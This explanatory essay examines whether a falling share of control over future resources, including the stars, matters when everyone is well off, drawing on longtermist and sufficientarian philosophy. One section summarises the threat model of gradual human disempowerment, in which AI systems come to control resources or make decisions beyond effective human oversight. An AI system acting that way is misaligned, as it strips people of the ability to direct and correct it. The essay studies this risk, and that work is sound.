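# Whether a Shrinking Share of Influence over the Future Matters When Everyone Is Well Off

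## What a share of the future is, and how it can fall while welfare rises

A party's share of the future is the fraction it controls of all resources and of the power to decide their use. The party can be a person, a country, a species, or everyone who holds a particular set of values. Relative decline is a fall in that fraction. A party can be in relative decline while it grows richer, and people who think about the very long run disagree over whether such a party has lost anything.

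A group that holds 10% of an economy with an output of 100 has 10. If output grows to 10,000 while the group's share falls to 1%, the group has 100. It is ten times richer even though its share is a tenth of what it was, while everyone else's total has grown from 90 to 9,900.

The amount a group holds is its share times the total, so it rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks by. Here the total grew a hundredfold while the share shrank tenfold. This can go on for a long time. If output grows by 5% a year and the group's share shrinks by 3% a year, its holding grows by a little under 2% a year (1.05 × 0.97 ≈ 1.02). After a century, the group is about six times richer and its share has dropped from 10% to about 0.5%.

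Whether the group has lost anything depends partly on the comparison. It has 90 more than it had before, but 900 less than it would have if output had grown just as much and the group had kept its 10% share. That outcome may never have been possible, though. If the newcomers who took over most of the economy also produced most of the growth, keeping them out would have left the group with a larger share of a much smaller economy.

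### Three reasons to mind

The most obvious reason to mind a falling share is that it can put the group in danger. Neighbours who control 99% of everything can outbid the group for land and energy, so its 100 buys less than its 10 once did, or they can take what it has by force. This worry is about the group's own welfare and safety, so a reliable enough guarantee of both would resolve it.

Unequal standing is a different complaint, about how people relate to one another. People who are safe and comfortable may still object to living as dependents of others who hold 99 times as much, and some egalitarians think such a gap is bad in itself. Equal votes, equal treatment in court and ordinary respect might remedy much of this inequality in standing without any transfer of wealth.

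A group whose share of the future shrinks loses influence over which values the future serves. Suppose that the group's welfare is secure and that nobody looks down on it. Its members want to leave wild places wild, and they would put everything they can spare into doing so. If their share of resources fell from 10% to 1%, the most they could protect would fall from a tenth of whatever there is to protect to a hundredth. The rest of the resources would go to purposes that other people chose. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of endless temples to somebody's favoured god. The group would still have something to complain about, even though its members are well off and respected.

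That makes loss of influence a non-welfare reason, in the sense that it would remain even if everyone's welfare were secure. The label can mislead, because the values at stake may themselves concern welfare. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total happiness would use a bigger share to bring more happy people into existence. If the utilitarian's share falls, those people never live. But everyone who does live may be very well off, so no one's welfare has suffered.

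In real cases all three reasons tend to occur together, and it is easy to answer one and believe you have answered the others. "Everyone will be rich" is a decent reply to the fear of poverty and a partial reply to the complaint about standing, but it doesn't answer someone who minds the loss of influence.

### Longtermism and the size of the future

Influence over the future matters more the bigger the future is, so this complaint comes mostly from longtermists. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main concern, or the main concern, in deciding what we ought to do now. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines it more strictly as the view that in most of the choices people now face, or at least in most of the important ones, the possible effects on the far future mainly determine what they ought to do. By "far" he means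 more than 1,000 years away.

Tarsney gives two reasons to think so much is at stake in the far future. First, even if humanity never leaves Earth, and dies out when the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot for complex life, it could have some 500 million years left. Second, descendants who settled other star systems could draw on vastly more resources than anyone can today. *Universe's resources*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, collects estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of how many people could live in the future. According to the entry, an Earth that kept roughly its present population for another billion years would have about 10<sup>16</sup> people in all, while the stars within reach could sustain about 10<sup>35</sup>.

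One objection to longtermism is that the size of the future does not matter if we cannot predict how our actions will affect it. Tarsney tested this objection with two simple models. The case for longtermism held up well for someone who maximises expected value and is willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but on some plausible assumptions about the world, it depended heavily on those probabilities.

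### How much there is to share

The accessible universe is all the stars and galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach. It has an edge because the expansion of space is accelerating. A light signal sent today will eventually reach some distant galaxies, but those beyond a certain distance are receding too quickly for it ever to arrive. Astronomers call this limit the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that most of the galaxies in deep-field photographs already lie beyond it. Although we can see these galaxies as they were long ago, we can never reach them.

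The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the edge of the region we could ever affect 16.5 billion light years away. Inside it he counts about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those we can currently observe. These contain between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. The region loses about three galaxies a year, and its volume shrinks by only one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach.

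Forethought uses a figure of roughly 10<sup>22</sup> accessible star systems, in the middle of Ord's range. Astronomers' counts are lower. *A Map of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, uses older satellite data and a deliberately conservative density of stars. It places the "outward limit of reachability" about 15.5 billion light years away, close to Ord's limit, and estimates that the signals we send will pass about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars on the way there. A rougher count in the University of Arizona's *How Many Stars are in The Milky Way?* (2025) multiplies 100 billion stars per galaxy by at least 100 billion galaxies to get 10<sup>22</sup> stars in the whole *observable* universe. Less than 5% of those would be within reach, or fewer than 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars. Bostrom's estimate, in the EA Forum entry, is lower still, at 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> stars.

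So 10<sup>22</sup> is a defensible but generous estimate. Nobody knows how many faint dwarf galaxies there are, and the reachable total also depends steeply on how fast spacecraft can go. Ord points out that volume grows with the cube of distance, so a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light would put only a thousandth as much matter within reach. He adds that about 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and that it may be impossible to use either. For the question of shares, it matters that the total is finite but not how large it is, since a fall from a tenth to a hundredth is the same fall whether the total is 10<sup>20</sup> or 10<sup>22</sup>.

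### Why a finite total matters

In the worked case, the group's share fell tenfold but the total grew a hundredfold, so the group ended up with ten times as much. Now suppose that various parties have claimed all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable star systems, and that the group holds 10% of them, or 10<sup>21</sup>. If its share falls to 1%, it keeps 10<sup>20</sup> and the other 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> go to someone else. The number of reachable systems can't grow to make up the loss, so the amount the group holds now rises and falls with its share.

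A party whose share kept shrinking at a steady rate would start to lose resources in absolute terms well before every star had an owner. An economy on Earth can grow by a steady percentage each year, at least for a while. A civilisation spreading through space at a constant speed gains resources only as fast as the sphere around it expands, so Tarsney's settlement model has the potential value of civilisation growing with the cube of time. Cubic growth is fast at first, but its percentage rate keeps falling. If a party's share of such an expansion shrank by 3% a year, its holdings would peak about a century after the expansion began and then decline.

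Better technology could get more out of each star, so a party with a shrinking share of a fixed stock might keep producing more for some time. That growth also has a limit. Forethought notes that a unit of resources can support only so much computation, and that current physics seems to allow only a finite, if astronomically large, number of ways to arrange the matter and energy within reach. Ord mentions two ways the limit could be very high. Computing takes less energy in the cold, so a civilisation could get far more from the same fuel by waiting for the universe to cool, if hardware could work at such temperatures. And if anyone learned to draw usable energy from dark energy, the unknown component that drives the universe's accelerating expansion, the supply would grow without bound.

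Dark energy also affects whether there is an edge at all, because an event horizon exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy never changes, and he warns that his limits may not hold if something substantially different replaces it. That assumption is less certain now than it was in 2021. According to *ΛCDM* (2025), the DESI collaboration, which maps the positions of millions of galaxies, combined its measurements with data on supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, and found 3 to 4 sigma evidence that dark energy varies. Physicists conventionally treat that as suggestive, but short of a discovery. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reviews the follow-up work, which shows that no single dataset accounts for the signal, but that its strength depends on which data researchers combine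 and how they analyse them.

Taken literally, the best-fitting model predicts that the expansion of the universe will eventually stop accelerating. *ΛCDM* calls the model's behaviour surprising and points to shortcomings in the formula behind it, so its forecast for the next hundred billion years is unreliable. If the acceleration did stop, a civilisation might go on reaching new galaxies indefinitely. A party with a shrinking share could then again have a growing amount, provided its share shrank more slowly than the total grew. The best current assumption is that the reachable resources are finite, but there is a real chance that this is wrong.

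### Values, and when shares become permanent

How much a party minds holding fewer resources depends on what it wants them for. Values are linear if twice the resources produce twice the value, without limit in practice. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible has linear values. Values are satiable if a modest amount of resources almost fully meets them, as with most people's wish for a long, comfortable life among friends. In the worked case, both kinds of party are better off with 100 than with 10, but only the one with linear values has much use for the 900 it did not get.

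It also matters whether a lost share can be won back. Lock-in is an event after which a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes effectively permanent. Forethought's main examples are the creation of a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, and the allocation of territory in space. It suggests that groups might divide space in rough proportion to their power at the time of settlement. A group whose share of the world economy had fallen from 10% to 1% by then might permanently get only about 1% of the stars.

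### Why advanced AI made the question pressing

Advanced AI could cause humanity as a whole to decline in relative terms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people could lose economic power to AI systems. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. In "relative disempowerment", people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but gradually lose influence over the economy.

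Workers' share of output can shrink while their total wages rise. Payments for human labour have made up about 60% of US output for more than a century. If that fell to 6% while output grew a hundredfold, total wages would still be ten times what they were. Kulveit and colleagues consider a labour share that tends towards zero, with people living well on returns from capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income. The economy would be thriving by the usual measures, but almost all of its activity might eventually go towards AI operations with no connection to anything people want. They regard this as an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life never drops below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its choosing.

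The historical record gives this scenario only limited support. The labour share stayed near 60% through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex ones, whereas AI could come to do nearly all cognitive work better than people can. Even if the labour share falls, the human share may not, because money that shifts from wages to profits goes first to the owners of capital, who are people. Influence then moves from some humans to others. Humans as a whole lose influence only if AI systems come to control resources themselves, or to make decisions on such a scale that nobody can effectively oversee them. Kulveit and colleagues think both could happen.

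The timing makes the matter urgent for longtermists. Forethought treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across all intellectual work, as a key moment of lock-in, partly because humanity might hand over control then, intentionally or not. It also thinks widespread settlement of space might follow soon after. If so, people's share of economic power could be falling fastest just as those who hold power begin to divide up the stars.

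## The case for resisting a falling share even when everyone is well off

Somebody who would mind losing influence over the future even if everyone were rich, safe and respected is relying, knowingly or not, on an argument with five premises:

1. Most of what we can still gain or lose lies in the long-term future.
2. Whoever controls the resources of that future will decide which values they serve.
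3. Several parties with different values will share that control.
4. For some of those values, more resources mean proportionally more value.
5. The division may settle early and then last.

If all five are true, a party with linear values loses something enormous, perhaps for good, when its share falls before the division settles.

The first premise is ordinary longtermism. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10<sup>16</sup> as a typical low-end estimate of how many people are still to live. Even if ten billion of them live in the next hundred years, they will be only one in a million of the total. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, also expect a vast number, counting sentient beings of every kind in the future of human-originating civilisation.

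The fourth premise requires only some parties to have linear values. MacAskill and Assadi, in their paper for Forethought, consider a reason to think that many will. Suppose a person's preferences have the form U = f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral causes. As spending increases, f levels off, while g keeps rising at a roughly steady rate. Someone with a faint interest in doing good will at first spend almost everything on themselves. As they get richer, each extra unit spent on themselves adds less, until a unit spent on moral causes adds more and all further spending goes there. So the very rich would put nearly all their resources into moral causes unless they had no moral wishes at all. MacAskill and Assadi warn that these could be the wrong causes. If the causes differ from person to person, it matters a great deal who has the surplus. Whether people's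 preferences have this form is disputed.

Opponents of the argument mostly dispute its later premises rather than the size of the future. Some think a small guaranteed share is enough because extra resources soon stop adding much value, which contradicts premise 4. Those who think it doesn't matter who holds the larger share often expect values to converge, which would make premise 3 less important. Believers in moral trade think a party can trade with others to have them use their own resources to serve its values, so premise 2 matters less than it seems to. Others doubt premise 5. *On Owning Galaxies*, for example, attributes the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies to a lack of imagination. Someone could also accept all five premises and still not resist, because holding on to a share might create risk and conflict that outweigh its value.

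### Four routes from resources to values

Premise 2 is easiest to see where a party uses what it owns, as when the group that wants wild places kept wild leaves its own land alone. Owners can also invest, and Greaves and Tarsney discuss charitable funds that would grow for a very long time before anyone spent them. If the returns outpace the growth of the economy, the fund's share rises although its managers have taken nothing from anybody. However, governments might seize the money, and later managers might want different things. A head start could matter far more in space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that a country or company that grabbed resources beyond Earth early might gain a billion times the energy Earth receives from the Sun, and could then outgrow its rivals without violence.

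Resources also help in bargaining. The wilderness group could pay a neighbour to spare a valley, or join a coalition that votes to protect it. The more the group owns, the more it can offer and the longer it can hold out for a good deal. But this kind of influence isn't proportional to the group's share. In an assembly that decides by simple majority, three parties with 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes are equally powerful, because any two can outvote the third. If there are only two parties, one with 51% of the votes decides everything, and it loses all of that control if its share falls to 49%.

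A party with power over the rules can influence what happens to other people's resources. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends how the world should handle advanced AI. In its epilogue, people hold claims on distant galaxies and may sell them for assets on Earth. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that those who were rich before AGI would end up with much of the cosmos. It compares the scheme to privatisation in Russia after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control within a decade. The post would forbid the sale of claims. Even if everyone started with the same claims, the eventual division of the galaxies would be very different depending on whether sales were allowed. A reader of the post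 added that the rich can spend money to get the laws they want, so wealth and power over the rules may soon end up in the same hands.

Rules could be enforced across interstellar distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers putting superintelligent surveillance on the craft that settle the galaxy, to enforce agreements between star systems too far apart to police each other. It also suggests that compulsory taxation might be the best way to pay for public goods on a galactic scale, which would let whoever wrote the tax code direct resources they did not own.

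People can also influence the future by shaping the minds and institutions that come next. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, MacAskill expects AI systems to take over more and more of the economy, advise heads of state, run armies and guide ordinary people through ethical dilemmas. Many people won't have strong views on the decisions they hand over, so the AI systems will have a lot of discretion. A handful of companies currently determine how the systems will use that discretion, and within each company only a few people have primary responsibility. MacAskill thinks their choices could also set precedents for the character of superintelligence. These people may have far more influence on the future than their wealth would suggest, so a share has to include the power to decide as well as property.

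### From survival to shares

Longtermists worried about delay before they worried about shares. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It puts the number of stars there at about 10<sup>13</sup>. Computers powered by one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. On those figures, each century of delay loses about 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives. If we count only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives every second.

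Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should devote themselves to reducing existential risk rather than to settling space sooner. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He thought much the same follows from any view on which a significant part of what is good adds up across people and is not discounted too heavily over time.

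Bostrom's argument does not depend on who settles the supercluster. He assumed only that the future lives would be worth living, reasoning that any civilisation capable of colonising the supercluster could probably ensure this. He later turned the conclusion into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

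Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that the stakes were astronomical but thought Bostrom had drawn too narrow a conclusion from them. He argued that the whole path civilisation takes matters, including how happy people are and what norms they live by. Preventing a catastrophe changes that path, but smaller changes can persist too. The framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote still affects policy and is hard to amend. Beckstead granted that preventing extinction would do more good than making the future a millionth better by improving social norms. But effort spent on preventing extinction may not achieve more, because that also depends on how hard each problem is and how many people are already working on it.

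In a later restatement, Beckstead added that the waste might lie solely in the quality of future lives rather than their number.

Beckstead sent his argument to Bostrom, who replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Bostrom thought they might, because many sufficiently good civilisations might drift towards the best path over time. But he acknowledged that some things, including global values, might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the future might vary with them in the same way. Much of the later debate depends on which possibility is right.

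More recently, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) used illustrative numbers to compare improving the future with ensuring survival. In its example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future it gets if it survives is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the remaining risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising the quality of the surviving future to the maximum would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. These figures compare the size of the two problems, not how easy they are to solve. MacAskill regards doubt about how easy they are to solve as the strongest objection to his approach, and claims only that the two problems are of roughly comparable priority.

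### Dividing the stars

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that where a surviving future falls between dreadful and superb depends partly on how different groups divide up resources. They oppose a view they call Dichotomy, on which the future will almost certainly have either close to no value or some specific very high value, and nothing we do could land it in between. If Dichotomy were true, Maxipok would be roughly right, because all that would matter is making the high-value outcome more likely.

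One defence of Dichotomy holds that the best use of resources is far better than nearly all others. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". If valorium is a thousand times better than most alternatives, a civilisation that makes it has a magnificent future, and one that makes one of those alternatives has next to nothing by comparison. This all-or-nothing picture assumes that civilisation as a whole chooses what to make. If separate groups settle separate territories, some may make valorium while others don't, and the future could then have anything from about 0% to 100% of its potential value, depending on how much of the cosmos is controlled by the groups that make it.

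The same reasoning applies if most societies tend towards a near-ideal form, as long as some groups don't. It also applies within groups, since individuals may divide their resources among their own pleasures, worthwhile causes and mistaken ones. Since groups may get territory roughly in proportion to their power at the time of settlement, MacAskill and Assadi conclude that a slightly larger share of power for better moral views at that time could slightly raise the expected value of the entire long-term future. This change isn't drastic, so it doesn't count as reducing existential risk. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of the paper, therefore lists influence over which groups control resources among the new priorities for longtermists.

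The argument seems less certain if there is a low ceiling on how much value the universe can contain. A group with good values might then bring the total close to the ceiling with only a modest share, unless other groups used their resources to create something bad, such as suffering.

A further objection, from a reader of the EA Forum version of *Against Maxipok*, is that if the universe were divided among vast numbers of groups rather than two or three, differences between territories would tend to average out. Most futures would then have similar total value, and the main thing would be to avoid extinction before the division. Averaging does remove the effect of luck in particular places, but the average still depends on how common each set of values is. If good values prevail in 10% of a million equal territories and the rest are worthless, the future has 10% of its potential value, and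 raising the share of good territories to 11% would raise the total to 11%. The objection does show that winning over any one territory would achieve very little. A useful action would have to shift values in a great many of them, presumably before the settlers set off.

Another reader in the same discussion thought Dichotomy too strong a view to attribute to Bostrom, and proposed a weaker one, that most of the mistakes we could lock in would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. The reader accepted an exception, in which the universe is split evenly between a civilisation that would use it well and one that wouldn't. On this view, a large enough loss of share is itself an existential catastrophe. If only one party's use of resources had any value, a fall in its share from 10% to just under 1% would qualify, while a fall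 from 10% to 9% would lose a tenth of the future's value without qualifying.

### What a slightly larger share is worth

MacAskill and Assadi give a formula that keeps the two ways of improving the future apart:

ΔEV<sub>x</sub> = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

Here x is the action being considered and b is the baseline of wasting the time or money one controls. ΔEV<sub>x</sub> is how much more expected value x yields than b. P<sub>x</sub> and P<sub>b</sub> are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and b. K<sub>x</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the expected values of the future under x and b, given that no catastrophe happens, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as zero. The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact,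 which comes from changing how good the future is if we avoid one.

An action can reduce existential risk and still make the future worse overall. In one example, governments could set up a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If the future without that government is worth 100 points provided humanity survives, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The net effect is a loss of 4 points, but under Maxipok, governments should still go ahead.

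Suppose an action would change only the share of resources used according to one set of values. Suppose also that this use is perfect and every other use is worthless, so a future with a 100% share would score 100. The action would raise the share from 10% to 11%, so K<sub>b</sub> is 10 and K<sub>x</sub> is 11. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% either way. The existential impact is therefore (0.8 − 0.8) × 10 = 0, and the trajectory impact is 0.8 × (11 − 10) = 0.8. To do as much good through survival alone, the action would have to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 88%.

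That comparison overstates the value of the larger share because it assumes that everyone else's resources go to waste. If the others would use theirs half as well, the future scores 55 with a 10% share in the best hands and 55.5 with an 11% share. The trajectory impact is 0.4, and raising the chance of survival by about 0.7 of a percentage point would match it. In general, an extra share is worth only the difference between what its new owner would do with it and what its old owner would have done. If a party produces v per unit of resources and everyone else produces w, moving a fraction Δs of all resources to that party adds Δs(v − w) to the value of the surviving future.

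Even small changes can matter by this reckoning. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that longtermists should attend to any event if decisions about it could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. In the example where all other uses are worthless, a rise in share from 10% to 10.01% would be enough. If there are 10<sup>22</sup> star systems to divide, that increase is 10<sup>18</sup> of them.

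Even so small a shift may be hard to bring about reliably. Greaves and Tarsney point out that talented people have been trying to change values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and that such improvements, unlike extinction, have no clear mechanism to make them last. They are very uncertain whether trying is worth the effort. MacAskill and Assadi answer that lock-in may provide that mechanism this century, but lock-in would not reduce the competition and would probably increase it.

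### Good values or our values

So far we have assumed a single measure of value. MacAskill and Assadi make the impartial version of the argument, that a larger share should go to good values, whoever holds them. The partial version is that a larger share should go to *our* values because they are ours.

The wilderness group's share might fall from 10% to 1%, with the difference going to people who want to build temples. On the impartial version, this makes the future worse if wilderness is a better use of the stars than temples. If temples are better, the future has improved, and the wilderness group has no complaint about its value. They might even have reason to help reduce their own share. If the two are equally good, nothing important has changed.

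The partial version gives a different result because each group uses its own measure. By the wilderness group's values, v is greater than w, so the group has lost something. The temple builders could have said the same if they had been the ones in decline. So only the partial version directly gives every declining group a reason to resist. On the impartial version, a group also has to assume that its values are better than those of whoever is gaining on it. Most groups will readily assume this, but when two groups disagree about whose values are better, the assumption can't be true of both.

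The impartial version also gives humanity as a whole less reason to resist a falling share than one might expect. In an essay in *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill note that AI systems running society could reach a near-best future if they converged on the right moral view and acted on it. Humanity's share might then be tiny without making the future any worse. Kulveit and colleagues' complaint that humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing is closer to the partial version, which critics call parochial.

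The distinction is less clear for people who don't believe in objective moral facts. MacAskill suggests that they can replace the correct moral view with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Two people might reflect perfectly and still end up with different preferences. Each would then have a separate measure, and the impartial version starts to resemble the partial one. It still differs from defending one's own side, because a member of the wilderness group might find, on reflection, that the neighbours' values were closer than their own group's to what they would endorse. They should then want the neighbours to have more influence.

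The partial reasons also conflict in a way that reasons to avoid extinction do not. Shares add up to 100%, so one group can raise its share only by lowering someone else's. If groups fight over shares, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect those with the correct values to be more likely to win. As one reader remarked in the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but getting them to agree on which values to lock in would be much harder.

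## The case that a small guaranteed share is enough

The idea that a small share is enough comes from an older argument about money. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that economic inequality is not wrong in itself. If everyone had enough, he thought, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. He imagined ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If the units are divided equally, each person gets four and everyone dies, but an unequal division could save eight. Each person's survival depends on getting five units, regardless of how much the others get.

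Frankfurt called this the doctrine of sufficiency. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), a critical paper, explains that "enough" is a standard of reasonable contentment, which can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. People who have enough might still benefit from more, but they can reasonably take little interest in getting it. Frankfurt also worried that people who keep comparing themselves with others lose sight of what they want for themselves. He would presumably tell a group whose share of the future is falling from 10% to 1% to disregard the 10% and work out what it wants resources for and whether 1% is enough for that.

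Contentment may be a poor guide, though. *Why Equality Matters*, a review in the New Rambler Review of Frankfurt's later book *On Inequality*, objects that contentment is too adaptable to have much moral importance. Deprived people learn to settle for little, and some very rich people are not satisfied with plenty. Frankfurt accepts that preferences adapt, and that a person who then wants less needs less to have enough. This is awkward if the good is influence, because people whose families have had no say over anything beyond their own homes for generations may not miss it, but that hardly shows that they have lost nothing.

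### Enough influence

"Enough" is harder to define for influence than for income. Influence can mean control over something of one's own, such as a body, a house or a valley, or it can mean a say in decisions that bind everybody. A valley where nobody else may build is just as wild whether the neighbours own nine valleys or ninety-nine, but how much a vote can achieve depends on how many votes other people have. Rondel (2016), replying to Frankfurt, suggests that egalitarianism is most compelling as an ideal for social relations, where it makes sense to compare people's positions. Shared decisions are a clear case. So the sufficiency view is more convincing if the wilderness group gets some territory of its own than if it gets 1% of the votes in a galactic parliament.

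Most people's desire for power may be satiable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power. Both options give them power over one life in expectation, so this preference suggests that they value the first unit of power far more than the next nine.

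In that example, though, the loser of the gamble loses control of their own life. Suppose instead that everyone's life is safe, and we offer someone either one extra galaxy for certain or a 10% chance of ten. A person who wants a quiet retreat should take the certain galaxy. A utilitarian who wants to fill galaxies with happy people has no reason to prefer either.

### What a small fraction could buy

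A small share could be generous if the economy grows enough. Under the heading "Cornucopia", Bostrom and colleagues argue that advanced AI could make the economy so large that a small fraction of output would "nearly max out" many values with diminishing returns. They imagine 5% of world output paying for a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, along with futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would cost about $300 trillion a year. World output would therefore have to reach about $6 quadrillion a year, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one adjusts for price differences between countries.

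That is about six doublings, which would take about two centuries at the pace of the past century, when world output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that once machines can emulate human brains, the economy might double every year or even every month.

When a society is that rich, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid achieves little more than one that gives nothing. But if 0.1% of a state's output were enough to give the whole world an excellent quality of life, the step from 0% to 0.1% would matter far more than the step from 0.1% to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They apply the idea to animals too.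 A planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and very slightly about animal welfare will allow factory farming in a poor society but discourage it in a sufficiently rich one, whereas a planner who doesn't care about animals at all will never discourage it.

Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to get a future like this. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or a single all-powerful actor could happen to be slightly generous. Only the first gives people a guaranteed share, though they might live just as well in the second, at that actor's discretion. 80,000 Hours, discussing the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, says that some versions of it could look like a utopia, where people are happy and flourishing but lack influence because benevolent AI systems control society.

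People could also be owed a guaranteed share. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If other people build superintelligence, she shares the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she receive a commensurate share of the benefits.

The cornucopia argument covers only values that are "resource-satiable", have at least a little support and no direct opposition, and lose out to more popular values only because resources are scarce. Bostrom and colleagues do not go on to discuss linear values, for which 0.1% of the resources achieves only 0.1% of what all the resources could, however rich the world becomes. They still think the other 99.9% matters. They consider it especially important not to squander the potential for growth, and estimate that the stars within reach could support 10<sup>58</sup> or more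 digital minds.

### One part in ten thousand

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the other party has a very strong moral claim to the rest. They expect that people will eventually be able to build conscious digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Such "super-beneficiaries" might need fewer resources to live, think thousands of times faster and feel more intense pleasure. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A simple utilitarian would conclude that we should give these minds everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

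Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get 100% of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

C is about 99.99% as good as B by a total utilitarian's standard. They suggest it may also be more than 90% as good as A by an ordinary human's standard, because 0.01% of the resources of an enormously wealthy civilisation would still be far more than humanity has today. They recommend trying to make C more likely and both A and B less likely. If each side had an even chance of getting everything and saw losing as worth nothing, its prospects would be worth 50% of its ideal. Under C, one side gets 99.99% of its ideal and the other gets perhaps 90%. C also hedges against the possibility that either side is mistaken about morality.

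This works only because the side with satiable wants gets the smaller share. If humans took 99.99% and left 0.01% for the super-beneficiaries, humans would gain at most another tenth of their ideal, while the utilitarian would lose nearly everything. The 90% figure is an estimate for ordinary human wants. A human total utilitarian would also be pleased with C, but because the super-beneficiaries would use the other 99.99% as the utilitarian wished.

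### A billion star systems each

Suppose humanity's guaranteed share is 0.1%, ten times its share under policy C. If 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach, 0.1% of them is 10<sup>19</sup>, or a billion for each of 10 billion people.

A billion star systems is about 1% of a galaxy with 100 billion stars. If each star supports ten billion people, as Bostrom assumed in *Astronomical Waste*, one person's allotment could house 10<sup>19</sup> people. Even on Bostrom's lower estimates of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> stars, everyone would get between 100,000 and 10 million. It is hard to think of anything a person could want for their own life that would take more.

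The calculation assumes that the population stays at 10 billion. Thirty doublings would reduce each person's share from a billion star systems to about one (2<sup>30</sup> ≈ 1.07 × 10<sup>9</sup>), and digital minds could double very quickly by copying themselves. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a society might require anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough wealth beforehand to support it. Under such a rule, people who multiplied would use up only their own stars.

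### Life in a common-sense utopia

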